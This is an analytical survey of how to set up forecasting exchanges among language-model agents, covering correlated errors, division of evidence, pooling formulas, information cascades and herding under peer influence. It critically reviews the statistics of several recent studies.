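Before any agent sees another's forecast, the organiser chooses the models, the documents each one reads, whether they exchange reasons or only numbers, and how often they may revise. Agents that share the same evidence and tend to make the same errors can learn little from each other, so a poor choice of models and documents can make the exchange pointless.

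### Copies of one model

The simplest group consists of several copies of one model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly such copies' errors are correlated. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with one right and one wrong answer to choose from. For each pair of agents, they correlated the records of right and wrong answers. Two copies of the same model, working separately, had an average error correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. The average for two different models was 0.40. By the formula for the effective number of forecasters, three copies at 0.68 are worth 1.27 independent agents, and three different models at 0.40 are worth 1.67.

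More copies of Llama didn't help when Begin's team let 5, 10, 20 or 40 of them bet against each other in a simulated market, with the final price as the group's answer. Accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6%, compared with 70.2% for one copy on its own. The effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.68 in these markets, not much above the 0.59 for Llama copies that worked separately, so most of the shared error was there before any exchange.

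A short derivation shows what the correlation means for copies. Suppose the model gets question q wrong with probability e(q), and its average error rate over all questions is ē. If two copies answer independently, the correlation between their errors is

Var(e(q)) / (ē(1 − ē)).

A model that is equally likely to fail on every question gives a correlation of 0. A model that always repeats its answer has an e(q) of 0 or 1 on each question, which gives a correlation of 1. So for copies, the correlation mostly measures how repeatable the model's answers are.

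An organiser shouldn't aim for a low correlation for its own sake, because agents that guess at random have uncorrelated errors but contribute no information. Raising Llama's temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered its correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and its accuracy by about two points. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy fell to 62%.

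Begin and colleagues trace part of the correlation to preference training, in which a model learns to produce the kind of response that raters prefer. They compared versions of the same models from before and after this step:

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
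| Princeton's Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Princeton comparison shows the largest rise in correlation, but the earlier version was barely better than guessing, and guessers have uncorrelated errors. The two Tulu comparisons are better evidence. Preference training can't explain all of the correlation, because a Llama model without any such training still had a correlation of 0.36. The rise also isn't clearly a loss, because the larger Tulu model gained ten points of accuracy while its copies became more alike, and most organisers would prefer one better agent to several worse ones that err separately.

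Assigning the copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. This reduction was nearly as large as that from adding a second model family, and it required only a change of prompt. Splitting a group between two models also helps less than it might seem, because with five copies of each, 20 of the 45 pairs are still copies of the same model. With the averages above, such a group would have a mean correlation of about 0.52 and be worth 1.8 independent agents, compared with 2.2 for ten agents that all differ.

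All these figures come from questions chosen because people tend to get them wrong in the same way, which may inflate the correlations. Most of the models were small.

### Different models, same evidence

Using models from different companies makes their errors more independent, but less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

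These are rates of agreement, not correlation coefficients, so they shouldn't be used in the formula for the effective number. Two models could fail independently and still agree whenever both failed, because each question had one tempting wrong answer. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly would also be counted as agreeing on an error. Even so, an organiser who picks the best model from each of three companies should expect their remaining mistakes to overlap.

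Web access is another reason forecasting agents may agree. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok forecast all 104 matches of the tournament about a day before kick-off. Each agent searched the web and gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. No agent saw another's forecast, yet all four rated the same result most likely in 92% of matches. Their probabilities for the first-named team correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with those implied by bookmakers' odds.

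These agents had all drawn on the same public information, but if they had exchanged forecasts first, an observer could easily have attributed their agreement to the exchange or to herding. Claude cited the odds in every forecast and Gemini in only 12%, but Gemini's forecasts also stayed close to the odds. In each of the eight matches where the picks differed, one agent disagreed with the other three and the odds were nearly even. Ding and colleagues conclude that disagreement appeared where the signal was weakest, not where an agent had found something the others had missed.

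Unanimous picks were also unreliable. The two most accurate agents each picked the wrong result in 33 matches, and the group was split in only eight, so all four must have shared a wrong pick in at least 25. These errors are not evidence of bad reasoning, because football is hard to predict and the bookmaker's odds did no better at picking results. On a Brier score summed over the three outcomes, where giving each outcome a probability of one third would score 0.667, the odds scored 0.469 and the best agent 0.471. But four agents that separately arrive at the bookmaker's forecast will gain almost nothing from sharing it with one another.

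A weaker model may therefore be worth including if it makes different errors from the others. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested this with 70 forecasters in 16 overlapping comparisons on ForecastBench, a running test of forecasts of real events. They excluded the best forecaster in each comparison and combined pairs of weaker ones, using weights learned on separate questions. In 11 of the 16, at least one pair matched or beat the excluded forecaster. Each comparison had about 70 pairs to choose from, which made it easier to find one that did, and adding more models brought no consistent gain. The forecasts were combined by weighted average, without any discussion between the models, so an exchange has to improve on that average to be worth running.

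### When models see a crowd's forecast

The early evidence came from models that are now three years old. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) took the median of 12 models' forecasts on 31 questions from a live forecasting tournament. This median had a Brier score of 0.20, against 0.19 for the median of the human forecasters and 0.25 for always saying 50%. The difference between the model and human medians was not significant, though with 31 questions the study could rule out only fairly large differences. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the 12-model median, so combining a strong model's forecasts with those of weaker models doesn't always improve them.

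The second experiment was closer to a forecast exchange. GPT-4 and Claude 2 each made a forecast, were shown the human median, and could then revise. They were given no reasons for the median, only a reminder that crowds are hard to beat but sometimes wrong. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Both models made larger revisions when their first forecast was further from the median.

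The models did not make full use of the human median. A plain average of the model's first forecast and the human median scored 0.12, significantly better than either model's revised forecast. There was also no control in which the models reconsidered their forecasts without seeing the human median, so some of the improvement might have come from a second look. The averaging result doesn't depend on such a control, because an organiser could have done better by taking the midpoint regardless of why the models' forecasts improved.

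### Three different models or three copies

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, ran the experiment most directly relevant to the choice of forecasters. They used 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters. All the models had finished training before the questions appeared. The agents in each group of three first forecast separately, then read their peers' forecasts and reasons and gave revised forecasts. At both stages, the group's forecast was the median of its three agents' forecasts.

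The groups differed in two ways. Some combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others consisted of three copies of one of these. And either every agent received the same three summaries of background information, or each received a different one. The researchers had another model write these summaries from forecasters' comments on the site. Here is the effect on log loss:

| Agents | Information | Before | After | Change | p |
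|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Copies | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Copies | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

The first row is the paper's main finding, a relative improvement of about 4%, but it is fragile. Running four independent tests at the 5% level gives a 19% chance of at least one false positive, so the usual correction is to require a p-value below 0.05/4 = 0.0125. Neither this result nor the same comparison on the Brier score (p = 0.014) meets that threshold. Schneider and Schramm state that they made no correction.

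The lack of a gain for copies is also weaker evidence than it sounds. With divided information, the study was likely to detect a change in the copies' log loss only if it was about 0.06 or more, three times the improvement in the first row. (The paper's text gives 606 observations for each condition with copies, but the reported statistics match 202.) With shared information, nearly all of the apparent harm came from Gemini, whose log loss rose by 0.052. GPT-5's changed by +0.009 and Sonnet's by −0.002. Discussion among copies may therefore have hurt Gemini, but it seems to have made little difference to the other two models.

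The design does allow a comparison between the rows. With shared information, groups of different models improved by 0.020, while groups of copies worsened by 0.020. That gap of 0.040 is about two and a half standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. Both kinds of group had the same chance to reconsider, so a second look alone doesn't easily explain why only one of them improved. This is the study's best evidence that model diversity matters, although the comparison was chosen after seeing the results. The experiment also didn't measure whether the different models' errors were less alike, as the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out.

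The researchers had expected exchanges to help most when each agent held unique information, because the agents would then have something new to share. They found no such pattern. Agents given all the summaries forecast no detectably better than agents given none, so the summaries may have contained nothing useful to share. The experiment therefore can't show whether language-model agents pool private evidence, only that different models may gain a little from reading each other's reasoning.

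### Giving each agent different documents

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, set out to make the private evidence matter. Their system, InfoDelphi, starts with up to 30 short documents about a question and works as follows:

1. A keyword-based score called BM25 ranks the documents by relevance to the question.
2. The most relevant half becomes public, and every agent reads it.
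3. The system deals out the other half in turn, so that each of three agents holds documents the others lack.
4. Each agent states a probability and a rationale.
5. Each agent reads the others' probabilities and rationales and forecasts again.
6. A formula combines the final forecasts.

When there are 30 documents, each agent reads 15 public and 5 private ones. The agents are copies of GPT-5.4-mini, so any diversity has to come from the documents, the roughly even split, and chance. The test set contains 375 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket.

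The researchers then changed one feature at a time:

| Version | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, two rounds | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| One round, no exchange | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Three rounds | 0.196 | 75.7% |
| Probabilities without rationales | 0.211 | 70.4% |
| All documents public | 0.193 | 75.7% |
| 30% public | 0.191 | 75.5% |
| Documents split at random | 0.188 | 76.2% |
| Simple mean of final forecasts | 0.196 | 74.9% |

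The full system's score of 0.178 in the table came from a good run, so readers should be a little suspicious of the table's apparent support for every design choice. Over three runs in the paper, the same system with the same model averaged 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009. Compared with that average, making all documents public worsens the score by only 0.004, and splitting them at random doesn't worsen it. The third round's score, which looks bad next to 0.178, is unremarkable next to 0.189.

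Two effects remain. Exchanging forecasts with rationales still improved the average score from 0.208 to 0.189. It also helped the other two models tested, improving DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.184 to 0.163 and the weaker Llama 4 Scout from 0.209 to 0.204. The version without rationales scored 0.211, more than two standard deviations worse than the average full run. An organiser can fairly conclude that reasons helped these agents, but not that two rounds are better than three.

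The headline comparison mixes two changes. Li and colleagues report that InfoDelphi beats standard debate by 0.178 to 0.202, and attribute the gain to the division of evidence. But their standard debate also took a simple mean of the final forecasts, while InfoDelphi used its own formula. The paper contains all four combinations:

| | Simple mean | InfoDelphi's formula |
|---|---|---|
| All documents public | 0.202 | 0.193 |
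| Half the documents private | 0.196 | 0.178 |

Dividing the documents improves the score by 0.006 with a simple mean, which is less than the variation between runs. It improves the score by 0.015 with the formula, though this again depends on the good run. The claim that divided evidence is "the key enabler" of useful discussion is much stronger than these numbers support.

### How the formula weighs confidence

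InfoDelphi's formula works in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at 50% and grows without limit towards certainty. If agent j's final forecast has log-odds ℓⱼ, the weight of that forecast is |ℓⱼ|, its distance from 50%, and the group's log-odds are

Σ |ℓⱼ|ℓⱼ / Σ |ℓⱼ|.

Li and colleagues justify this by saying that agents with stronger evidence make more extreme forecasts. In their data, the most extreme quarter of forecasts was right 94.7% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the least extreme quarter.

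The formula behaves oddly well in one of the small cases from earlier. Take agents A and B, whose independent evidence led them to put A's chance of winning at 75% and 20%. The log-odds are ln 3 and −ln 4, and the formula gives

((ln 3)² − (ln 4)²) / (ln 3 + ln 4) = ln 3 − ln 4 = ln(3/4).

That is odds of 3 to 4, or 43%, which equals the ideal pooled forecast. The cancellation works for any two agents on opposite sides of 50%, provided they started from even odds and hold independent evidence. If both had read the same report and said 75%, the formula would correctly return 75%. The formula fails when the agents' independent evidence points the same way. Forecasts of 75% and 80% should then pool to 92%, but the formula gives 78%, because a weighted average can't be more extreme than the most extreme forecast in it.

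For the same reason, one of the paper's worked cases can't be right as printed. It combines final forecasts of 11%, 8% and 8% into 6%, but the formula gives 9%.

These cases concern forecasts made before any exchange. Once the agents have read each other's forecasts, B's forecast already reflects some of A's evidence, so treating the two as independent counts that evidence twice. The formula also gives the most confident agent the most influence, even if that confidence is unjustified, and a participant who wanted to mislead could exploit this.

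### Does private evidence prevent herding?

Li and colleagues also found that the variance between agents' forecasts fell by 90–92% over the exchange, both when all documents were public and when a random split gave each agent private documents. With the relevance-based split, it fell by 73%. They interpret the smaller drop as a sign that private evidence protects agents from social pressure. But agents in the random split also had private evidence, and they converged as strongly as agents that had none, so private documents alone don't explain why more disagreement remained under the relevance-based split.

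It is also unclear why an organiser should want agents to still disagree after exchanging forecasts, since ideal reasoners would end up agreeing. An agent that still disagrees may have resisted herding, or it may have failed to take in what a peer knew. An organiser can tell which happened only by checking the forecasts against outcomes, and the random split scored 0.188, about the same as the full system's average.

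The mathematical argument for dividing the evidence has a similar gap, because it leaves out errors that come from the agents themselves. It splits each agent's error into a part from public documents and an independent part from private ones. If the two parts have equal weight and are equally variable, the correlation between two agents' errors is 0.5, and with no public documents it is 0. But three copies of GPT-5.4-mini can misread different documents in the same way, and the copies that Begin and colleagues tested made correlated errors without reading any documents.

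The paper gives an example of this failure, in which three agents forecast whether Israel would strike Iran by 30 November 2025. All three cited reports of the strikes in June and gave a probability of 98%. After reading each other's answers, they moved to between 99.5% and 99.8%. The question resolved No. Their separate articles repeated the same evidence because they covered the same event, yet the agents treated each other's certainty as further support. Moving from 98% to the group's final 99.6% raised the log loss from 3.9 to 5.5.

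The number of documents is therefore a poor measure of the amount of evidence. An organiser who divides a file among agents should check whether the parts contain different facts. The survey's advice to report how much the evidence overlaps, along with how diverse the models are, seems right.

### Numbers or reasons

Li and colleagues explain the value of rationales with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory that processing a signal can't add information about its source. They argue that if agents exchange only numbers, each agent's later forecasts are reprocessed versions of its first, so they can't become more informative about the outcome.

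This can't be right in general. B's second forecast depends on its own documents and on A's number, which depends on A's documents. In the alternating announcements of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, exchanging probabilities alone moves B from 20% to 43%. The inequality implies that the group can't end up knowing more than all its documents contain, but one agent can still learn what another knew. In Schoenegger's second experiment, real models also improved after seeing only a single number from a human crowd.

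InfoDelphi's agents still scored 0.211 when they saw only probabilities, slightly worse than the 0.206 they scored with no exchange. A better explanation is that they couldn't infer the evidence behind the numbers without knowing what their peers might have read. The crowd median came with a prompt explaining what it was and that it was usually hard to beat. The agents had no such context for a number from another copy that had read unknown documents.

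An agent that reads a peer's rationale doesn't have to infer the peer's evidence from its forecast. One question asked whether buyers would commit between $1.8 billion and $2 billion to a sale of the cryptocurrency token Monad. Two agents had read about a record-breaking, oversubscribed sale and forecast 97% and 93%. The third had the sale page, which gave a figure of $276 million, and forecast 1%. When the other two read its reason, both dropped to 1%. If they had seen only its forecast, following the majority would have kept them wrong.

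Exchanging reasons can help even when no agent has private information. Another question asked whether Google would release Gemini 3.0 on 28 November 2025. All three agents had the correct release date, 18 November, but misread the question as asking whether the model would be released by 28 November, and gave probabilities of at least 93%. After the exchange, all three gave 3%. They may have noticed the mistake from each other's reasons or simply by rereading the question. InfoDelphi had no reflection control, so we cannot tell which explanation is right, either here or for the overall improvement from the first round to the second.

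The benchmark's documents predate the market's formal resolution, but not always the event that decides it. In one example, about whether a token sale had passed 1.8 billion dollars, an agent cited a Polymarket page that already showed the outcome as No. The task in such a case is to find the page, and dividing the documents among three agents makes it less likely that they all overlook it. Two agents about to compete against each other, by contrast, have no document that contains the result. Each knows something about its own preparation, but neither piece of information determines who wins.

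### New evidence or better use of it

In InfoDelphi, the organiser holds all the documents and deliberately divides them among the agents. Giving them all to one agent didn't improve its forecasts. A single agent that read everything and reasoned step by step scored 0.216, worse than the 0.201 scored by an agent that read nothing, though the prompts also differed, so the documents may not explain the whole gap. The group's advantage over the agent that read everything can't come from having more evidence, because both had the same documents.

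The benefit of dividing evidence among agents may come from handling it in smaller portions. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies that idea without any discussion. Many forecasting systems have a model read all the evidence and produce one probability. LEAP instead asks how probable the evidence would be under each outcome, as in "this report is three times as probable if A is going to win", and combines these likelihoods afterwards. Chen and colleagues report improvements on most measures of accuracy and calibration with the same evidence. This suggests an option between exchanging bare probabilities and exchanging free-form reasons. An agent could state how strongly each piece of evidence points to an outcome, and its peer could discount anything it had already seen.

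A less flattering possibility is that exchange mostly makes overconfident agents hedge. Suppose an agent is 86% sure of every answer and right 74% of the time. Its expected Brier score is

0.74 × 0.14² + 0.26 × 0.86² = 0.207.

If it said 74% instead, it would score 0.192 without learning anything about the questions. InfoDelphi's case is similar. Its agents' forecasts lay on average 36 points from 50%, and the group was right on 74.1% of questions before the exchange, with a Brier score of 0.206. Hedging alone could in principle have produced about half of the reported improvement.

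Accuracy is a partial check on whether hedging explains the gains, because moving a forecast towards 50% doesn't change which side of 50% it is on. Over three runs, InfoDelphi's accuracy rose from 73.8% to 76.7% with the exchange, or about 11 questions in 375, so at least some agents switched to the correct side. For Llama 4 Scout, accuracy rose by only one point, and hedging could still explain its small gain.

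Schneider and Schramm's results don't look like hedging either. When forecasts move towards 50%, very good and very bad scores normally become less extreme, so the spread of log losses shrinks. In all four of their conditions, the spread grew after the exchange. For different models with shared information, the standard deviation rose only slightly, from 0.608 to 0.618, but hedging would normally have reduced it. With no useful new information and no sign of hedging, the likeliest source of their gain, if it is real, is that a model sometimes recognised a better argument from a different model. A weaker model may also have learned to follow stronger ones. Gemini did worst on its share of the questions, and an organiser could get that benefit by leaving it out.

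She can test for hedging. She averages the agents' first forecasts on past questions in log-odds and finds the single multiplier for those averages that gives the best score. A multiplier below 1 moves forecasts towards 50%, and one above 1 moves them away. She then applies it to the averaged first forecasts on new questions and compares the results with the agents' forecasts after an exchange. Peng and colleagues ran a related control on their pairs of weaker models and found that recalibrating individual forecasts couldn't generally explain the gains from combining them. Neither Li's team nor Schneider and Schramm report such a comparison for an exchange.

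The multiplier won't always be below 1, because averages of partly independent forecasts tend to be underconfident. The World Cup agents were underconfident even individually, because their favourites won more often than they had predicted. Discussion that made those agents less confident would have made their forecasts worse.

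## Deciding what each agent sees of the others

After choosing the forecasters and handing out the documents, the organiser has to decide what the agents will see of one another. A forecast is sealed if the agent commits to it before seeing anyone else's, and open if the agent can already see earlier forecasts. Agents can revise all at once or take turns. They can read each other's messages or only a running total, and the messages can include names, credentials, stated confidence or past results. These choices affect how much of the agents' evidence reaches the final forecast, though most of them add no evidence about the event.

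### How a cascade starts

One argument for sealed forecasts comes from economics. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that people who reason correctly can still copy each other's mistakes when they choose in turn and see the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them.

Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a contest, and each agent in a line must name the winner. Each agent has a private signal that points to the true winner 70% of the time, and the signals are independent given the winner. If an agent's evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own signal.

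1. The first agent names the side its signal favours, so its choice reveals its signal.
2. If the second agent's signal agrees, it names the same side. If not, the two signals cancel out and it follows its own. Its choice reveals its signal in both cases.
3. If the first two choices differ, the third agent is back in the first agent's position.
4. If the first two choices agree, the third agent makes the same choice whatever its own signal. Say the others chose A and its signal favours B. The odds on A are (7/3)² × 3/7 = 7/3, which is still a 70% chance.
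5. The fourth agent knows that the third would have chosen A either way. It learns nothing from that choice and faces the same decision as the third, as does everyone after it.

The first two signals are both right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. Otherwise they disagree and the process starts again. The cascade that eventually forms is therefore wrong with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. If undecided agents tossed a coin instead of following their own signals, that probability would be 25%.

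No agent in this line has made a mistake. The third agent would be right only 30% of the time if it followed its own signal against the other two. Doing so would give the fourth agent new evidence, but an agent whose only goal is its own accuracy has no reason to do it.

The line still beats a lone agent, since 84.5% of cascades are right, but its accuracy never exceeds that figure, however long it gets. With sealed votes, a majority of eleven of the same agents would be right 92.2% of the time. The cascade forms after only 3.4 choices on average, and later choices add no information. An observer who treated ten successive choices of A as ten independent signals would be 99.98% sure of A, when the right figure is 84.5%.

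A good reason to have agents exchange probabilities instead of votes is that it prevents this particular cascade. After two choices of A, the third agent would say 93% if its signal favoured A and 70% if it favoured B, so anyone who knew the set-up could infer the signal from the forecast. Exchanging probabilities doesn't prevent the cascade if agents round heavily or don't infer a peer's evidence from its forecast. InfoDelphi's agents apparently couldn't make that inference.

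With two possible outcomes and a fixed list of choices, a group can lock into the wrong answer only if there is also a limit on how convincing a private signal can be, as Chen (2026) explains in a review of earlier theory in *Herding with Multiple States*. *Steering the Herd* (2025) gives the exact condition for this kind of line. If an agent's signals are right with probability q, its choice reveals its signal only while the shared belief lies between 1 − q and q. Two choices of A by agents whose signals are right 70% of the time move the shared belief in A to 84.5%. The next 70% agent would then choose A whatever its signal, but an agent whose signals are right 90% of the time would still choose B if its signal favored B. If agents must take turns, the best informed should therefore go last. If it went first, its choice would move the shared belief straight to 90%, and none of the 70% agents'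 choices would reveal their signals.

People don't behave quite like the agents in the model. According to *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), a meta-study of such experiments found that people follow their own signals more often than they should. This makes their own choices less accurate but gives later choosers more to learn from.

An organiser can test whether her agents give too much or too little weight to others' decisions with a task like the one in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025). A language model receives a private clue of known accuracy, sees the decisions of one to three advisers, and states a decision and a confidence. In the investment version, the clue and each adviser are right 70% of the time. If the clue conflicts with one independent adviser, an ideal reasoner should give the adviser's answer a 50% probability. If it conflicts with two who agree,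 the reasoner should give their answer 70%. An agent is herding if it gives the advisers' answer a higher probability than the ideal reasoner would.

### A running total that everyone can see

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested how visible popularity counts affect large populations of language-model agents. The researchers, mostly at Cornell University, adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them.

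Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran 17 worlds. In one, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any recommendation counts. In eight weak-influence worlds, 720 agents took turns and saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. In eight strong-influence worlds, agents also saw the songs sorted by that count.

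The researchers measured herding by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the songs' shares of recommendations from their shares in the independent world, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure from Music Lab under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. The ratio is lower under strong influence because sorting the list affected people much more than it affected the models.

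The parallel worlds also favoured different songs. The first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the independent world did, in all 13 models under strong influence and in 12 under weak influence. For people, this was true only when the list was sorted.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, herded less. The other models diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did. Models that scored higher on a general capability index also diverged less. The rank correlation was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second fell just short of significance. Because the reasoning models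 also tended to score higher, a sample of 13 models is too small to tell whether reasoning or general capability made the difference.

Popularity among people moved back towards the independent ranking over time. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's sequence into halves and found that the second half matched the independent ranking better in 15 of the 16 human worlds. Among the models, the match sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, and the average change was about zero under strong influence. The match did not reliably improve among the models that herded less either. Popularity might still have moved back towards the independent ranking after more than 720 agents.

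Song choice is a matter of taste, so the experiment can't show that agents gave up accurate judgements for inaccurate ones. Following the counts may even be sensible for an agent that has to pick four songs by title, because the agents that produced the counts had read the lyrics. When the researchers let agents pick 12 songs, divergence fell, but the main patterns remained.

The comparison with humans is also loose. People listened to songs, downloaded them and sampled as many as they liked, whereas the agents read lyrics, gave recommendations and had to pick exactly four, so Hashemi and colleagues call the human figures a qualitative benchmark. The comparisons between a model's own worlds are much firmer, and show that displaying a count was enough to change what all 13 models recommended.

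### Reading the others' conclusions before voting

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz et al., 2026) studied questions that do have right answers. After something went wrong in a team task, the agents involved had to identify the component at fault. Each agent reviewed the session from its own position and wrote an assessment. In one condition it then voted privately, and in another it read a summary of everyone's assessments before voting. The researchers tested three models on Who&When, a collection of failures by small agent teams; RehabTeam, a simulated rehabilitation clinic; and TradingAgents, a simulated trading firm with twelve agents.

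| Test set and model | Accuracy, own assessment only | Accuracy, after reading all | Unanimous votes, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55.4% | 57.9% | 27% → 57% |
| Who&When, GPT-OSS 120B | 47.9% | 49.6% | 23% → 69% |
| Who&When, GPT-OSS 20B | 49.6% | 46.3% | 36% → 73% |
| RehabTeam, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63.3% | 58.0% | 39% → 69% |
| RehabTeam, GPT-OSS 120B | 46.7% | 44.7% | 10% → 62% |
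| RehabTeam, GPT-OSS 20B | 30.7% | 32.0% | 31% → 79% |
| TradingAgents, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.3% | 36.3% | 0% → 55% |
| TradingAgents, GPT-OSS 120B | 83.3% | 34.3% | 0% → 43% |
| TradingAgents, GPT-OSS 20B | 66.7% | 54.0% | 4% → 30% |

Reading the assessments raised unanimity in all nine pairs. Accuracy fell in six pairs and rose slightly in three, but only the three falls on TradingAgents were larger than chance would explain. Reading them therefore never clearly improved accuracy, and on TradingAgents it sharply reduced accuracy.

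Much of that failure came from a harmless oddity in the trading firm's data feed, which contained financial results from after the simulated date. Most agents mentioned this in their assessments. An agent voting alone usually named the real culprit. After reading that many of its peers had flagged the Fundamentals Analyst, it often kept the culprit on its ballot and added the analyst. In 82% of GPT-OSS 120B's votes, the agent kept the culprit and added an innocent component in this way. Because nearly all the agents added the analyst, it received at least as many votes as the culprit.

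Unlike the agents in the model's cascade, these agents kept their own signals, yet the group still lost the answer. The design made this unnecessarily easy, because the ballot allowed several names and the summary listed every component that more than one agent had flagged, which is a kind of running total. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest trying a ballot with one name and a summary without that list. Until somebody does, the size of the loss on TradingAgents is a poor guide to other exchanges.

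When the agents could question each other after reading the summary, this broke up the unanimity in eight of the nine pairs but did not restore the accuracy of the private votes. On TradingAgents, accuracy after questioning was still 17 to 35 points lower than with private votes, and the full procedure used four to six times as much text. On RehabTeam, questioning lowered the accuracy of all three models by another 13 to 16 points.

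### What happens when an agent reads a message

Batra and colleagues, whose debates reduced three agents to little more than one independent opinion, also looked at how single messages affect the reader. They interrupted agents that had just read their peers' responses and forced them to answer before they could write any reasoning. Among agents that ended up changing their answers, they checked how often this forced answer already matched the final one:

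| | After reading peers | After reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In many cases, then, the agent had reached its new answer before it wrote any justification, and the reasons it gave may not be what led it there. An organiser who reads "I found my peer's second point convincing" shouldn't treat it as a reliable account of why the agent changed its answer, or as a new argument for that answer.

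An early switch can still be a good one, since a model might absorb a sound argument while reading it. Peers' reasoning influenced Qwen more than their answers did. Seeing only a disagreeing peer's answer multiplied the odds that Qwen would choose that answer over its own by 1.8, and seeing only the peer's reasoning multiplied them by 3.7.

Seeing peers' reasoning can lead an agent away from the right answer as well as towards it, though. Hao and colleagues found 487 cases in which an agent kept its answer both when it reconsidered alone and when it saw only its peers' answers, but switched to a peer's answer when it also saw their reasoning. Of these switches, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong, and 175 from one wrong answer to another.

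The format and order of peer answers also affect how often agents switch their own. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, showed agents the same peer answers as counts, percentages, lists of names, individual answers, or individual answers with reasons. Agents switched most often when they saw reasons. When they saw counts or percentages, they rarely switched if more peers agreed than disagreed with them, and switched far more often otherwise. Agents also switched more when disagreeing peers came first, although Hao and colleagues found that order made little difference on the benchmark where they tested it. The organiser can easily avoid a consistent order effect by shuffling the answers for each agent.

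### Names, credentials and track records

A label can change the effect of a message even when its text stays the same. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels that told an agent which of two disagreeing responses was its own previous one and which was a peer's. The odds shifted towards the text labelled as the agent's own, by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7 depending on the model. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. A program that mixes up its labels would therefore distort the exchange, possibly without anyone noticing.

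The same researchers introduced a peer either as a tenured professor in the field or as an ordinary member of the public, and gave it a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table gives the factor by which each change multiplied the odds of the peer's answer over the reader's own:

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor instead of ordinary member of the public | 1.08 | 1.01 | 2.2 |
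| Strong instead of poor track record | 1.75 | 2.4 | 6.7 |

Track record had more influence than status in all three models, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. That is the right order, but the records in this experiment were only claims in the prompt, which the agents could not check.

Other experiments also find that rank has modest effects. In Cho and colleagues' tests, agents switched 51% of the time when the peer had a graduate degree and 46% when it had a high school diploma. Expertise in the subject of the question raised the rate from 48% to 55%. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) varied the authority behind a norm from a casual remark by a few people to an order from the top of the organisation. Across eight models, agents conformed 80% to 88% of the time and did not tend to conform more as the authority grew. This is a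 concern because a passing mention of what others think had as much effect as an order.

Real track records are harder to use than claimed ones. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) gave models a history of earlier interactions and asked them to pick the most reliable peer. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, most models did so more than 90% of the time. But an agent also has to decide how far to rely on the peer it picks.

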